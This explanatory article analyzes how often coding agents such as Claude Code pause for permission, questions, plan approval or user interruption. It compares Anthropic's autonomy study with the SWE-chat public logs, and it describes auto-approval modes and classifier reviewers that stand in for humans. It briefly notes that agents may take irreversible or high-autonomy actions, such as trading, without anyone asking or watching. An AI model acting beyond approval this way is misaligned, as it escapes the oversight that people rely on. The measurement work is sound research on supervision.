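# How often deployed coding and computer-use agents pause for human input

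## The kinds of pause and how they are counted

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a shell for running commands, a file editor or a web browser, in a loop to carry out a task. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor, write and change software. Computer-use agents click and type in websites or desktop programs. A person typically gives the agent a task and lets it work, but the work sometimes stops for human input because the product needs permission to run a command, the model asks a question, or the user has seen something go wrong. Developers and independent researchers both publish counts of these stops, which are relevant to how closely people supervise agents and how readily agents ask for help. However, the counts cover several different events and use different denominators.

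### The loop, the turn and the session

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex works through a request. The program adds the user's message to a set of standing instructions and sends the whole text to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, a single action such as listing the files in a folder. If the output is a tool call, the program runs it, appends the result to the text and queries the model again. This loop can repeat for hundreds of tool calls. It ends when the model returns a message for the user with no further tool call, and control returns to the user. Everything from the user's message to that stop is one turn.

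A session is one continuous piece of work between a user and an agent, made up of one or more turns. Claude Code writes each message, tool use and result to a file on the user's computer, according to Anthropic's documentation. Where a session begins and ends depends partly on how the software records it. Resuming yesterday's conversation adds to the same session, while "forking" it creates a new session with a copy of the old history, and an analyst who overlooks the copy will count the old pauses twice.

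The word "turn" has a second meaning, and mixing the two can invalidate a comparison. In the documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents on Claude Code's loop, Anthropic defines a turn as one pass through the loop. In its example, a user asks the agent to fix failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads two files, edits one of them and reruns the tests, then reports back. This is four turns by Anthropic's definition but one by Bolin's. Published counts of pauses generally follow Bolin's usage.

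### Five events

**Permission prompts** come from the product rather than the model. Before certain tool calls, such as deleting a file, the program halts and asks the user to allow or refuse the action. Claude Code can export telemetry (records of use) in which every permission decision is recorded with a "source" field, and Anthropic's monitoring guide lists the possible values. "Config" means that a rule or setting determined the outcome without a prompt, and "hook" means that a script attached to the product did. Four other values begin with "user" and mean that a person allowed the call once, allowed it permanently, refused it, or dismissed the prompt without answering.

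Counting "user" entries is mostly a reliable way to count prompts in the ordinary terminal program, but it can overcount in sessions that run through the SDK or without an interactive screen. When someone picks "don't ask again", the terminal program logs that choice once as "user" and logs later calls under the same rule as "config". The other sessions log those later calls as "user" too, so the count includes prompts that nobody saw.

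**Clarifying questions** are pauses the model chooses when it could have guessed and continued. Claude Code has a dedicated tool for them, AskUserQuestion, which shows the user one to four multiple-choice questions, such as which database to use for a new project. The tool call pauses the agent mid-turn, and the turn continues once the user answers. These calls are easy to find in a log because the tool has its own name. However, Anthropic's guide for developers explains that permission requests and AskUserQuestion calls reach an application through the same channel, so counting every use of that channel combines pauses the product forces with pauses the model chooses. The model can also skip the tool and end its turn with a plain-text question, which leaves no special log entry.

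**Requests to approve a plan** fall between questions and permission requests. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the code and writes a proposal, and in most configurations the product blocks edits to the source files until the user approves it. The user can approve and let the agent run, approve but review each edit, or tell it to keep planning. The model decides when the plan is ready, while the product enforces the wait. Approval changes the session's permission mode, and the telemetry records the exit from plan mode as the trigger for that change. A user who sends the plan back stays in plan mode, so counting mode changes captures approvals but misses refusals. A study could reasonably count these pauses as questions, as permission requests or as neither, and its totals will depend on that choice.

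An **interruption** occurs when the user stops the agent before it has finished. In Claude Code, pressing Esc cancels the running tool call, and the agent waits for new instructions. The transcript then shows a turn that ends mid-work without the usual closing message. Users can also correct the agent without stopping it by typing a message while it works. The agent reads the message when the current tool calls finish and adjusts within the same turn. A study that counts only stops and complaints made after the turn will miss these corrections.

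**Pushback** happens after the agent has stopped by itself, when the user corrects the result, rejects it, or reports that it doesn't work. In an example from Bolin's article, the agent announces that it has added an architecture diagram, and the user replies, "That's not bad, but the diagram is missing the bike shed." The log records this as an ordinary user message, and only its meaning in context makes it a correction. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model read the conversation up to each user message in *SWE-chat*, a collection of coding sessions from public software projects, and classify the message as a correction, rejection, failure report or no pushback. Some messages remain ambiguous whoever reads them. "Make it blue instead" may correct the agent's mistake or express a new idea. The paper also sometimes counts interruptions as "push back", so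 readers need to check which sense a pushback figure uses.

### Autonomy settings

How often the product stops for permission depends heavily on a setting chosen by the user, an employer or the developer. On cautious settings, the agent needs approval for nearly every action that edits a file, runs a command or reaches the network. Users can reduce the prompts with allow-rules, which approve a type of action in advance. For example, a programmer might let the agent run the project's tests without asking. Deny-rules block actions outright, and ask-rules force a prompt even where the general setting would not. Claude Code also has a built-in middle setting that lets the agent edit files in the working folder but still prompts for most other commands.

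A sandbox limits what the agent's commands can reach, for example by confining them to one folder and cutting off the internet. Codex can let commands run freely inside the sandbox and request approval only when a command needs to go outside it. The number of prompts then depends on what the sandbox allows. An agent that needs to download packages will repeatedly trigger prompts in a sandbox without network access, and those prompts are weak evidence of how cautious the model is.

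In some setups, an automatic reviewer approves or denies actions in place of a human. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes how Codex sends requests to cross the sandbox boundary to a separate agent, which approves or denies each one and gives a reason. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the sandbox stays the same. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar system, in which rules allow file reads and edits inside the project, while shell commands, web requests and other potentially more harmful actions go to a classifier, a model used only to allow or block them. A session log can therefore contain many reviews but no pauses for a human.

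Automatic reviewers also make these events harder to tell apart. When Codex's reviewer denies an action, Codex tells the agent to find a safer way or else to stop and ask the user, so a question that looks unprompted may result from that instruction. After three denials in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews in a turn, Codex aborts the turn with an interrupt, which a careless count would attribute to the user. Claude Code goes back to ordinary permission prompts after three blocks in a row or twenty in total.

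When the user switches approval off, nearly everything runs without a prompt, so the prompt count drops to almost zero. The count also drops to zero in a Claude Code mode for unattended use that refuses AskUserQuestion and every tool call that would otherwise need a prompt. A count near zero therefore doesn't show whether an agent may do almost anything or only what someone approved beforehand.

Settings can also change how often the model asks questions. According to Anthropic's documentation on permission modes, auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, unless the user's prompt or a skill (a reusable set of instructions) explicitly relies on them. Auto mode is now the default for interactive terminal sessions. A low rate of questions may therefore be partly due to the product the model runs in.

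### One session, several rates

In a hypothetical session with 4 turns and 50 tool calls, the user sees 6 permission prompts, answers 1 clarifying question and interrupts the agent once.

| Event | Count | Per tool call | Per turn | Per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | 6 | 0.12 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Clarifying question | 1 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Interruption | 1 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 1 |

The agent asked a question on 2% of its tool calls, in 25% of its turns and in 100% of its sessions. If one company published the 2% figure and another the 25% figure, the second company's agent would appear to ask questions more than ten times as often, even if both agents behaved identically. Even two "per turn" figures can differ this much, because the SDK counts each pass through the loop as a turn. If each tool call takes one pass, and each of the three turns that the user did not interrupt adds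 a pass for a closing message, the session has 53 passes and the question rate is 1.9%.

The best denominator depends on the event. Permission prompts are best counted per tool call, because each prompt concerns a particular call. Interruptions are best counted per turn, because a user can interrupt a given turn only once. Turns also suit clarifying questions, since a user would want to know how often the agent comes back with a question when given a piece of work. Session rates are harder to interpret because a long session offers more chances for every kind of event. Pushback should be counted per user message after the first, because a user opening a session cannot complain about work the agent has not yet done. In the invented session, one complaint would be a quarter of the user's four messages but a third of the three that could have contained one.

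Even over the same set of turns, the average number of prompts per turn does not determine the share of turns with a prompt. The table's six permission prompts over four turns average 1.5 per turn, but they could all have come in one turn or been spread across all four, so the share of turns with at least one prompt could be anywhere from 25% to 100%.

The form of a question also affects the rate. Suppose the agent in the invented session used AskUserQuestion, so the answer came back within the same turn. If it had asked in plain text, the user's answer would have opened a fifth turn, and the rate would be 20% instead of 25%. The interruption rate would also have fallen, although the user did nothing differently. Claude Code's telemetry logs a "user prompt" even for turns that the agent starts on its own, so anyone who takes those entries as the number of times a person spoke will overcount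 the turns and understate every rate.

The mix of sessions also affects these measures. If we add a second session to the first, with one turn, two tool calls and no pause of any kind, the share of sessions with a question falls from 100% to 50%. The rate per turn falls from 25% to 20%, and the rate per tool call hardly changes. Many new users with short tasks could cause the same drop across a whole product.

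The available data sometimes limits which denominator analysts can use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines both Claude Code and the company's API, which other firms use to run Claude in their own products. Anthropic can link requests into sessions for Claude Code but can't do so reliably for the API, so it analyzes API activity by individual tool call. Counting by tool call gives more weight to agents that make many small calls, such as coding agents that edit file after file.

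### Finished turns that look like questions

Clarifying questions in plain text are the hardest events to count. Bolin points out that the message that ends a turn often answers the user's request but may also be a follow-up question, and the agent's loop ends the same way in both cases. Claude's API attaches a "stop reason" to each response, but the usual value, "end_turn", means only that the model finished normally. Anthropic's measure of how long Claude Code works on its own also stops when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. This is reasonable for measuring time, but it does not distinguish the three cases.

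Someone has to read the agent's closing message to tell whether it stopped because it needs input. A search for question marks would count "The tests pass now. Shall I update the documentation as well?", where the agent has finished the job and is offering to do more, and would miss "I need the password for the test database before I can continue", where the agent is stuck. Counting AskUserQuestion calls excludes the offers but also misses the stuck agent.

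With many thousands of turns, researchers could have a language model do that reading, much as Baumann and colleagues do with users' messages, after checking candidate models against human labels. Even an accurate model can distort the count of a rare event. If 4 in every 100 turns end in a clarifying question, and the model finds all four but also mislabels 2% of the other 96, it will report about 6 in 100. That count is 50% too high, even though the model labels about 98% of all turns correctly.

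## Anthropic's analysis of Claude Code sessions

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a February 2026 study by Miles McCain and colleagues at Anthropic, used records of Claude Code sessions to measure how often Claude asks users for clarification and how often users interrupt it. The study found that Claude asks more often than users interrupt. It also found that more experienced Claude Code users are more likely to turn off approval altogether, yet interrupt more of the agent's turns. The samples are very large, but Claude did the classifying, and privacy rules kept the researchers from reading users' transcripts to check its work.

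### How Claude read the sessions

Anthropic studied activity in Claude Code and on Anthropic's API from late 2025 and early 2026. The Claude Code data covered whole sessions, but only from one product that people use overwhelmingly for software engineering. Anthropic sampled 500,000 of these sessions to compare questions and interruptions across easy and hard tasks. To find out why work stopped, it sampled 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. The API data consisted of 998,481 isolated tool calls from agents built by thousands of customers.

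The Claude Code figures cover only interactive sessions, so the question rate describes how often Claude asks when somebody is available to answer. They exclude scripted runs, where nobody is present to answer. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 sessions, reports that such runs make up a substantial share of activity.

To keep the sessions private, the researchers used an internal tool then called Clio and since renamed Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), written for outside researchers using the same tool, explains the procedure. A researcher writes a fixed set of questions, and Claude answers them for every conversation in the sample. The tool tallies the answers to multiple-choice questions. It groups open-ended answers by similar wording, and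 Claude then describes each group. Researchers see the totals and descriptions but never the conversations.

This protects users but makes mistakes hard to find. Anthropic acknowledges that a badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and that nobody can catch the error by reading the originals. Claude also tends to answer whatever it is asked. In a hypothetical case from Anthropic's guidance, a researcher asks about each user's attitude to running, and Claude decides that someone who wanted book recommendations must dislike it. Similarly, if a researcher asks why an agent stopped and doesn't offer "unclear" as an option, Claude will probably give a reason even when the transcript contains none.

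Some evidence supports the classifications. In the June study of 400,000 sessions, more than 90% of those that Anthropic's classifier labeled as writing or changing code showed changed lines in the automatic records. But recognizing that a file has changed is much easier than recognizing that a question was a real request for clarification. When Anthropic first validated the tool by hand, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit their cluster. That test covered only the topics of conversations, not judgments about the model's behavior, and the company tells researchers not to cite the accuracy figures for such judgments. For the February study, the researchers checked classifications against internal data where they could.

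### Questions and interruptions on harder tasks

Anthropic sorted sessions by the complexity of the user's goal and compared how often Claude and the user each stopped the work. Both rates rose with complexity, and Claude's rose faster. In its written findings, Anthropic describes the size of the difference in two ways that are easy to confuse because both use the phrase "more than twice as often".

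Anthropic found that Claude asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On the most complex tasks, Claude also stops to ask more than twice as often as people interrupt it, according to the study's summary of findings, which a member of a British investment professionals' forum reposted (Kostov, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*).

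Either claim could be true without the other. Suppose people interrupted 6% of turns on the hardest tasks. If Claude asked in 4% of turns on the simplest tasks and 9% on the hardest, its rate would more than double but would be only one and a half times the interruption rate. If Claude asked in 10% of turns on the simplest tasks and 14% on the hardest, it would ask more than twice as often as people interrupted, but its own rate would rise by less than half.

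The caption to Anthropic's chart of the two rates is consistent with the direction of both claims. It describes both lines rising, Claude's faster, with a sampling error below 0.9 percentage points in every category. But a faster rise doesn't establish either factor of two, and the written findings give ratios without the percentages behind them. Other figures in the study allow a rough lower limit on Claude's rate. People interrupt between about 5% and 9% of turns, depending on their experience. If they also interrupt at least 5% of turns on the most complex tasks, Claude must ask in more than 10% of those turns. Sampling error is far too small to explain a gap of five points.

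The margin covers only sampling error, which is how much the rate might change if Anthropic drew another 500,000 sessions and had Claude classify them in the same way. Claude may also mistake offers of further work for questions, which would inflate the rate in every such sample. Baumann and colleagues also found a different ordering in public logs, with fewer questions than interruptions.

Anthropic takes the fact that Claude asks more often on complex tasks as a sign that it has "some calibration about its own uncertainty", meaning that it asks more often when it is more likely to go wrong without an answer. The evidence fits this interpretation, but it also fits others. Complex tasks usually take more steps, and even an agent that asked at random, with no sense of its own uncertainty, would ask more often in longer turns. If it had a 1% chance of asking before each action, it would ask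 in about 10% of turns with 10 actions and 22% of turns with 25.

The complexity rating may add to the effect. Claude rated each task's complexity from records of the work, which could include the questions and interruptions themselves. A simple request that led to three questions and a correction may look harder afterwards than at the start. If so, some sessions were rated complex because they contained pauses. Rating complexity from the user's first message alone would avoid this problem but would miss difficulties that only emerged later.

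The researchers caution that "Claude may not be stopping at the right moments", that it may ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode may affect its behavior. Users may well choose Plan Mode more often for large jobs, which would explain part of the rise in questions with task complexity. Anthropic also trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, and a high question rate shows that this training has had some effect. Judging whether the questions were good would require working out what Claude would have done without an answer and examining the turns in which it guessed.

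### Why the work stopped

Anthropic's researchers had Claude examine each pause and interruption, along with the surrounding session, and give a reason for it. They then grouped these reasons and published the most common ones.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
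| To obtain test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before taking an action | 11% | To change the requirements mid-task | 5% |

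Only 13% of Claude's stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. The most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. For example, an agent that could store data in a file or a database might ask the user to pick. Such a question is more useful when the user has a preference the agent couldn't have guessed than when either option would do, but the table does not separate the two cases.

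Another third of the stops happened because Claude lacked information or access. In 21% of all stops it needed diagnostic information or test results, for instance from a program that only the user could run, and in 12% it needed a password, a token or other access. Many of these stops probably involved little judgment about whether to ask. An agent without the password to a database can look for another route or give up, but it can't do the job as requested. A high rate of such questions may only mean that users had not given the agent what it needed.

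Only 11% of stops sought approval before an action, which is the kind of pause people usually want before an agent deletes files or changes a live website. If Claude paused in 10% of all turns, it would have asked for approval in about 1% of all turns. That may be enough, because most coding actions are easy to reverse, and on cautious settings the product already requires permission for edits and commands, so the model has little reason to ask as well. The model's own requests matter more in sessions where the user has switched those prompts off, but Anthropic did not publish the reasons for stopping separately for such sessions. The table also does not show how often Claude took a risky action without asking.

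The exact percentages are less reliable than the broad order. Anthropic's later guidance cautions that two runs of the tool on the same data will produce different clusters, and it recommends multiple-choice classification for measuring how common something is. The tool also assigns each item to only one cluster, so the 11% may miss some requests for approval. For example, if Claude laid out two ways of migrating a database and asked the user to approve one, the stop could count as a choice of approaches or as a request for approval, but not both. The researchers also merged some related clusters by hand, and they describe the published list as incomplete. The listed reasons account for 92% of Claude's stops but only 68% of interruptions.

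Those interruptions had different causes. In about a third, the user supplied context or corrected the agent, which most people would call oversight. In another 17%, Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much. In 14%, the user had enough help or wanted to take over, which does not necessarily mean they had caught a mistake. If this mix were the same for all users, people would be interrupting to supply context or corrections in roughly 2% to 3% of turns. An agent that asked better questions might have prevented some of those interruptions, but not the ones where the user changed the requirements halfway through.

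### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

As users gain experience, they use full auto-approve more often and also interrupt Claude Code more often. Anthropic tracked users who had signed up after September 19, 2025. Among those with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran on full auto-approve, where the user does not have to approve any action by hand. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% of turns, for users with around 10 sessions, to around 9%.

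Default settings help explain why newcomers interrupt so little. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of the technical and safety features of deployed agents, reports that Claude Code in this period was read-only until the user approved an edit or a command. Users who see each action in advance can object at the prompt, so they have less need to stop the agent midway. Without the prompts, interrupting is one of the few ways to step in before the turn ends. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise Claude, and now let it work, watch what it does and step in when something goes wrong.

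That is a reasonable account, and the rising interruption rate counts against the idea that experienced users turn off approval and stop watching. But the study does not report interruption rates separately for sessions with and without auto-approval, so it can't show that the change of setting caused the rise. A rough calculation suggests that the change alone is unlikely to explain it. Suppose interruption rates depended only on the setting, and both kinds of session had the same average number of turns. For the overall rate to go from 5% to 9% while auto-approved sessions went from 20% to 40%, people would have to interrupt 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and only 1% in the others, which is possible but seems unlikely.

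Anthropic suggests an alternative explanation in a footnote: experienced users may take on harder tasks that naturally need more human input. The company's June study gives this some support. Claude took about five actions per prompt for users it rated as novices at the task and about twelve for experts, and the difference remained when Anthropic compared similar kinds of work of similar value. More actions mean more opportunities to interrupt. If people interrupt 5% of turns with five actions, and the chance per action stays the same, they will interrupt about 12% of turns with twelve. That increase is larger than the whole observed rise, even if people watch no more or less closely. The comparison is only suggestive, because the June study measured command of the subject rather than time spent with Claude Code, so an accountant using Claude Code for the first time could be rated an expert.

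The curves may also rise because the mix of users changes as the session count goes up. Everyone who kept using Claude Code for a while had a tenth session, but only very heavy users, averaging about five sessions a day, could reach 750 between late September and the study's publication in mid-February. These users may have preferred auto-approval and interrupted often from their first week. If so, the curves would rise as casual users dropped out of the data, even if no individual changed. Anthropic says the gradual shift toward auto-approval suggests "a steady accumulation of trust", but it would need to follow the same users over time to show that.

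Even at the higher rate, experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. In an uninterrupted turn, the user may have watched and approved every step or may not have been watching at all. The 9% of turns with an interruption are better evidence that someone was paying attention, although some of those users had just lost patience with a slow agent. Splitting the reasons for interruption by experience would help, because the case for active monitoring would be much stronger if corrections became more common with experience than if most of the increase came from users who wanted to take over.

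Refusing a permission prompt stops an action before it happens, while an interruption may come too late, a difference the rates do not capture. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) cautions that an interruption does not undo completed file changes and cannot recall an action outside the computer. Relying on interruptions is less risky in software because programmers can test the result and usually restore an earlier version. Anthropic notes that the same shift may be slower, or take another form, in fields where checking the work requires as much expertise as doing it.

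Auto mode is now the default in terminal sessions, so new users start without most of the permission prompts that earlier users had to switch off. If those prompts kept interruptions low among beginners, beginners should now interrupt more than 5% of turns. The February figures can't show whether this has happened, but a repeat of the study could.

### Human involvement on the API

The API data show a similar pattern across a broader set of agents. Claude examined each sampled tool call, along with the instructions and conversation before it, and judged whether a person was involved. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 73% of all calls. The figure was 87% for calls on tasks of minimal complexity, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for calls on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler or searching for unknown security flaws.

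These figures measure human involvement, not how often agents pause. A person can count as involved because they gave an instruction a moment earlier, even if the agent never stopped to ask anything. Comparing the 73% with the percentage of Claude Code turns that contain a question therefore doesn't show that API agents consult people far more often.

Anthropic suggests two reasons for the lower figure on complex tasks. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and complex work may come disproportionately from experienced users, who grant more independence. Anthropic cannot test the second explanation on the API, where it cannot measure how long a user has worked with Claude. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* also found less human supervision in longer turns. Using Claude Code telemetry from the customers of an engineering analytics company, it classed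 83% of the longest 0.1% of turns as having little human supervision, against 9% of turns below the 90th percentile in length. This is weak support because a turn in that study runs from one human input to the next, so a very long turn is almost bound to contain little human activity.

The involvement figures are upper bounds because Claude, which classified the calls, sometimes found human involvement where there was none. When the researchers checked its labels by hand, its "no human involved" labels were nearly always right. False positives can occur because an agent's input may contain human writing even when nobody is steering the agent. For example, a program that screens customer comments for abuse gives Claude messages from people who may not know that an agent exists. If one in ten of the "human involved" labels were wrong, the overall figure would fall from 73% to about 66%, and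 the share of calls with no visible human involvement would rise from 27% to about 34%.

The gap between simple and complex tasks is less certain than the individual bounds. If the classifier made the same proportion of mistakes on both, the gap would shrink only a little. But screening comments is a simple task, and the classifier may be more likely to detect a human who isn't there in that kind of work. If a fifth of the labels on minimal-complexity tasks were wrong and none on complex tasks, the 87% would drop to about 70% and the gap would nearly disappear. Errors concentrated on complex tasks would widen the gap. Anthropic publishes no error rates by complexity that would rule out either case.

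The 73% is also not the share of deployed agents that have a person involved, because the sample counts tool calls. Software engineering alone made up nearly half of the calls. Thousands of agents that each make few calls could run with nobody watching and barely change the percentage.

The riskiest calls would be the most informative about whether agents stop at the right time. Anthropic judged that 0.8% of the sampled actions, or about 8,000 calls, were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. It does not report how many of those involved a person. Claude scored groups of similar calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, with higher autonomy scores meaning that the agent appeared to act more independently. Deploying bug fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6 for risk and 4.8 for autonomy, while trading cryptocurrency for profit averaged 2.2 and 7.7. These scores can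 help rank kinds of work, but they do not show whether an agent asked anyone before a particular trade. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real, and it suspects that many of the riskiest calls came from security tests.

About 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. Anthropic expects the true share under direct human oversight to be no higher, again because Claude often overestimated human involvement. All of these bounds apply only to what Claude could see in the input to each call. For example, a customer's own software might hold all of an agent's emails until an employee has read them, but the agent would appear to be working alone in the API records.

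## Public session logs and why they show fewer questions

In SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues' public collection of coding sessions, Claude Code asks a clarifying question in about 3% of turns, and users interrupt it somewhat more often. Anthropic found more questions than interruptions, and its figures imply a question in over 10% of turns on the most complex tasks. Much of the gap probably exists because the two studies counted different things, and because the 3% figure covers all of SWE-chat's turns while the 10% figure covers only Anthropic's most complex tasks. Differences in users, autonomy settings and missing sessions may also contribute, but neither study measured how much.

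### How sessions enter the dataset

The sessions come from developers who install Entire, an open-source tool that records coding-agent sessions and links them to the project's version history. Baumann and colleagues search the code-hosting site GitHub for public repositories (project folders) that contain these records, then extract the prompts, replies and tool calls. Their first release, in April 2026, had about 63,000 user prompts. The second includes data through September 4 and has 229,000 prompts and 2 million tool calls, from almost 18,000 sessions in over 700 repositories.

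About 69% of the data comes from Claude Code. Most of the rest comes from seven other agents, including Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI. The paper calculates its rates of questions, interruptions and pushback from Claude Code turns only, so that readers can compare these rates with Anthropic's.

The researchers publish the transcripts after removing personal details and passwords, so anyone who doubts a figure can read the turns behind it. Anthropic's staff could not do this with their data.

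### Questions, interruptions and pushback

The paper sorts sessions into three modes by who wrote the code that the developer finally saved. In "human-only" sessions (25.0%), the agent wrote none of it. In "collaborative" sessions (33.9%), the developer and the agent both contributed, and in "vibe coding" sessions (41.1%), the agent wrote more than 99%. The modes don't show how much autonomy the agent had, because a developer can let the agent write everything and still approve each command by hand.

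| Share of Claude Code turns, by mode | First release | Second release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude asks a clarifying question | 1.1–2.6% | 3.0–3.2% |
| The user interrupts | 3.3–6.0% | 3.5–5.2% |
| The user pushes back afterwards | 39% | about 46% |

In the second release, users interrupted Claude more often than Claude asked questions, regardless of who wrote the code. The highest question rate in any mode was below the lowest interruption rate. The first release also suggested that Claude asked less during vibe coding, but the second doesn't support that finding, since question rates in the three modes differ by only 0.2 percentage points.

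The project's website gives a question rate of 3.4%, which can't be an average of the three modes because none of them is above 3.2%. Baumann and colleagues describe the website's figures as covering all "analyzed Claude Code prompt turns". The website doesn't explain the difference, but the most likely reason is that its total includes sessions with no assigned mode, perhaps because the record of who wrote which lines is incomplete. If those sessions supplied half of the turns, Claude would only have to ask a question in 3.7% of them to bring the average up to 3.4%. The website's other figures agree with the paper. It reports pushback in 45.7% of turns, or 50.2% including interruptions, which leaves 4.5% for interruptions alone.

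The overall question rate was only 1.4% in the first release, so it more than doubled in five months, but Claude's behavior probably changed much less. The paper also reports that when users wanted code written, Claude asked a question in 6.0% of turns in the first release and 6.8% in the second. When they wanted an explanation or tests, the rate was 2.6% and then 2.7%. Both rates should have risen sharply if Claude had started asking more than twice as often. A change in which turns the analysis included is a more likely cause. If so, choices within a single project can change a question rate by a factor of two.

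### What 8,601 question calls amount to

The paper's table of tool calls lists 8,601 calls to AskUserQuestion, Claude Code's question tool. That is 0.4% of all tool calls, or nearly 4 for every 100 user prompts and about one for every two sessions.

Questions can make up a smaller share of tool calls even as the number of questions per prompt rises. In the first release, 2,171 question calls made up 0.7% of about 308,000 tool calls, or 3.4 calls per 100 prompts. In the second release, the share fell to 0.4%, but the number per 100 prompts rose slightly, to 3.8. The share fell because agents made almost nine tool calls per prompt, up from five.

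Calls per 100 prompts still differ from the percentage of turns with a question. The calculation counts prompts from every agent in the dataset, but AskUserQuestion is a Claude Code tool. If Claude Code received 69% of the prompts, in line with its share of the data, it made about 5.4 question calls per 100 prompts. That would match a question in 3.4% of turns if each turn with a question contained 1.6 calls on average. This is plausible because Claude can ask a question, read the answer and ask another in the same turn.

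The question count leaves out requests to approve a plan, and some of these are counted as interruptions instead. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the last tool call was ExitPlanMode, which Claude Code uses to submit a plan for approval. In the paper's interpretation, users often step in between planning and execution, before the agent has changed any code. But Claude Code has normally already stopped by then to wait for an answer, so it is debatable whether the user interrupted it.

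Counting interruptions at the plan stage as pauses by Claude, rather than as interruptions by users, would make Claude's pause rate the higher of the two. If users interrupt 4.5% of turns, plan-stage interruptions make up about 0.7% of all turns. Reclassifying them would raise Claude's rate from 3.4% to about 4.1% and lower the interruption rate to about 3.8%. Including plans that users approved without objection would raise Claude's rate further. The first release had one plan submission for every two calls to the question tool.

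### The size of the gap

Anthropic's written findings don't give percentages for Claude's questions. Cosmic's *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells its own AI agents, reports that on the most complex tasks Claude asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted in 7.1%. These numbers deserve some caution because the post doesn't show where they appear in Anthropic's study. They do fit what Anthropic wrote, since the first is more than twice the second and 7.1% is within the 5% to 9% range that Anthropic reported for users with different amounts of experience.

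Anthropic's chart caption gives the sample as 500,000 sessions but does not state whether the rates are per turn or per session. The difference would matter a great deal at SWE-chat's average of almost 13 prompts per session. However, 7.1% is close to Anthropic's other interruption rates, which are per turn, so a mix-up of units probably doesn't explain the gap.

If Cosmic's values are right, Claude asked a question 2.3 times per interruption on Anthropic's most complex tasks, compared with about 0.8 times in SWE-chat. This ratio is more informative than the question rate alone because counting too many turns would lower the question and interruption rates by the same factor, leaving their ratio unchanged.

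SWE-chat's denominator includes sessions whose opening request was not written by a person. For *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) looked at the opening user request of each session in an early snapshot and kept the 1,589 that asked for new code or debugging. They then discarded 871 of these, mostly because an agent had written the text or another program had inserted it. The largest group was 523 plans that Claude Code had produced in plan mode. A person may still have started those turns, but an agent that receives a finished plan has less to ask about, and it may have asked its questions in an earlier session while drafting the plan.

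The effect on the overall rate is small if the problem is confined to opening requests. Opening requests make up about 8% of all prompts in the second release, so removing half of them would raise the question rate only from 3.4% to about 3.5%. Kim and colleagues did not check later prompts, where the problem could be better or worse.

### Questions in plain text and easier tasks

The best-supported explanation for the gap is that the two studies identified questions differently. In their appendix, Baumann and colleagues equate a stop for clarification with a call to AskUserQuestion. When the first release came out, they had not yet published their analysis code, and the project's repository carried only a notice that it was coming. But the numbers are consistent with counting only tool calls and no plain-text questions, because the 8,601 calls are enough to account for all the turns with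 questions that the paper reports.

Anthropic instead had Claude read the turns and judge why the work stopped, so its count can include a question at the end of an ordinary message. Agents do ask this way. *AM-Bench* (2026), a laboratory test of agents on underspecified tasks, records a run in which an OpenAI model working in Codex asked which company's transactions to look for and where to write the results. In another run, an agent's final message reported on an initial inspection and requested three missing pieces of information. A search for AskUserQuestion would miss both requests. These examples come from other agents, though, so they don't show how often Claude Code asks in plain text.

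One plain-text question for every three turns with a tool question would raise SWE-chat's question rate to its interruption rate of 4.5%. Matching the ratio of questions to interruptions on Anthropic's most complex tasks would take many more, about two plain-text questions for every turn with a tool question.

In Anthropic's list of reasons for stopping, about half of Claude's stops were to offer a choice of approaches or clarify a vague request, which suits a multiple-choice menu. Many of the others needed the user to type something or run a program. If Claude used the question tool only for choices and vague requests, counting tool calls would miss about half of its stops. The definition would then account for roughly a factor of two in the threefold difference.

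Anthropic's count may also include some offers of further work, but this error would have to be common to explain the whole gap. If Claude really asked in 3.4% of turns, the classifier would have to wrongly detect a question in about 7% of the remaining turns to produce a rate of 10%. Reading the closing messages of several hundred SWE-chat turns and counting the requests for input by hand would settle the matter directly.

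Task difficulty is the other well-supported cause. The 16.4% applies only to Anthropic's most complex tasks, while SWE-chat's 3.4% covers everything from large features to saving a file. Anthropic found that Claude asked less than half as often on the simplest tasks, which would put its rate there below 8.2%. Within SWE-chat, the rate is also higher for writing code (6.8%) than for explanations and tests (2.7%). Only 12.1% of the prompts in the second release are requests for new code, while 18.2% are requests to explain existing code and 12.6% concern version control, where the agent often has little to clarify.

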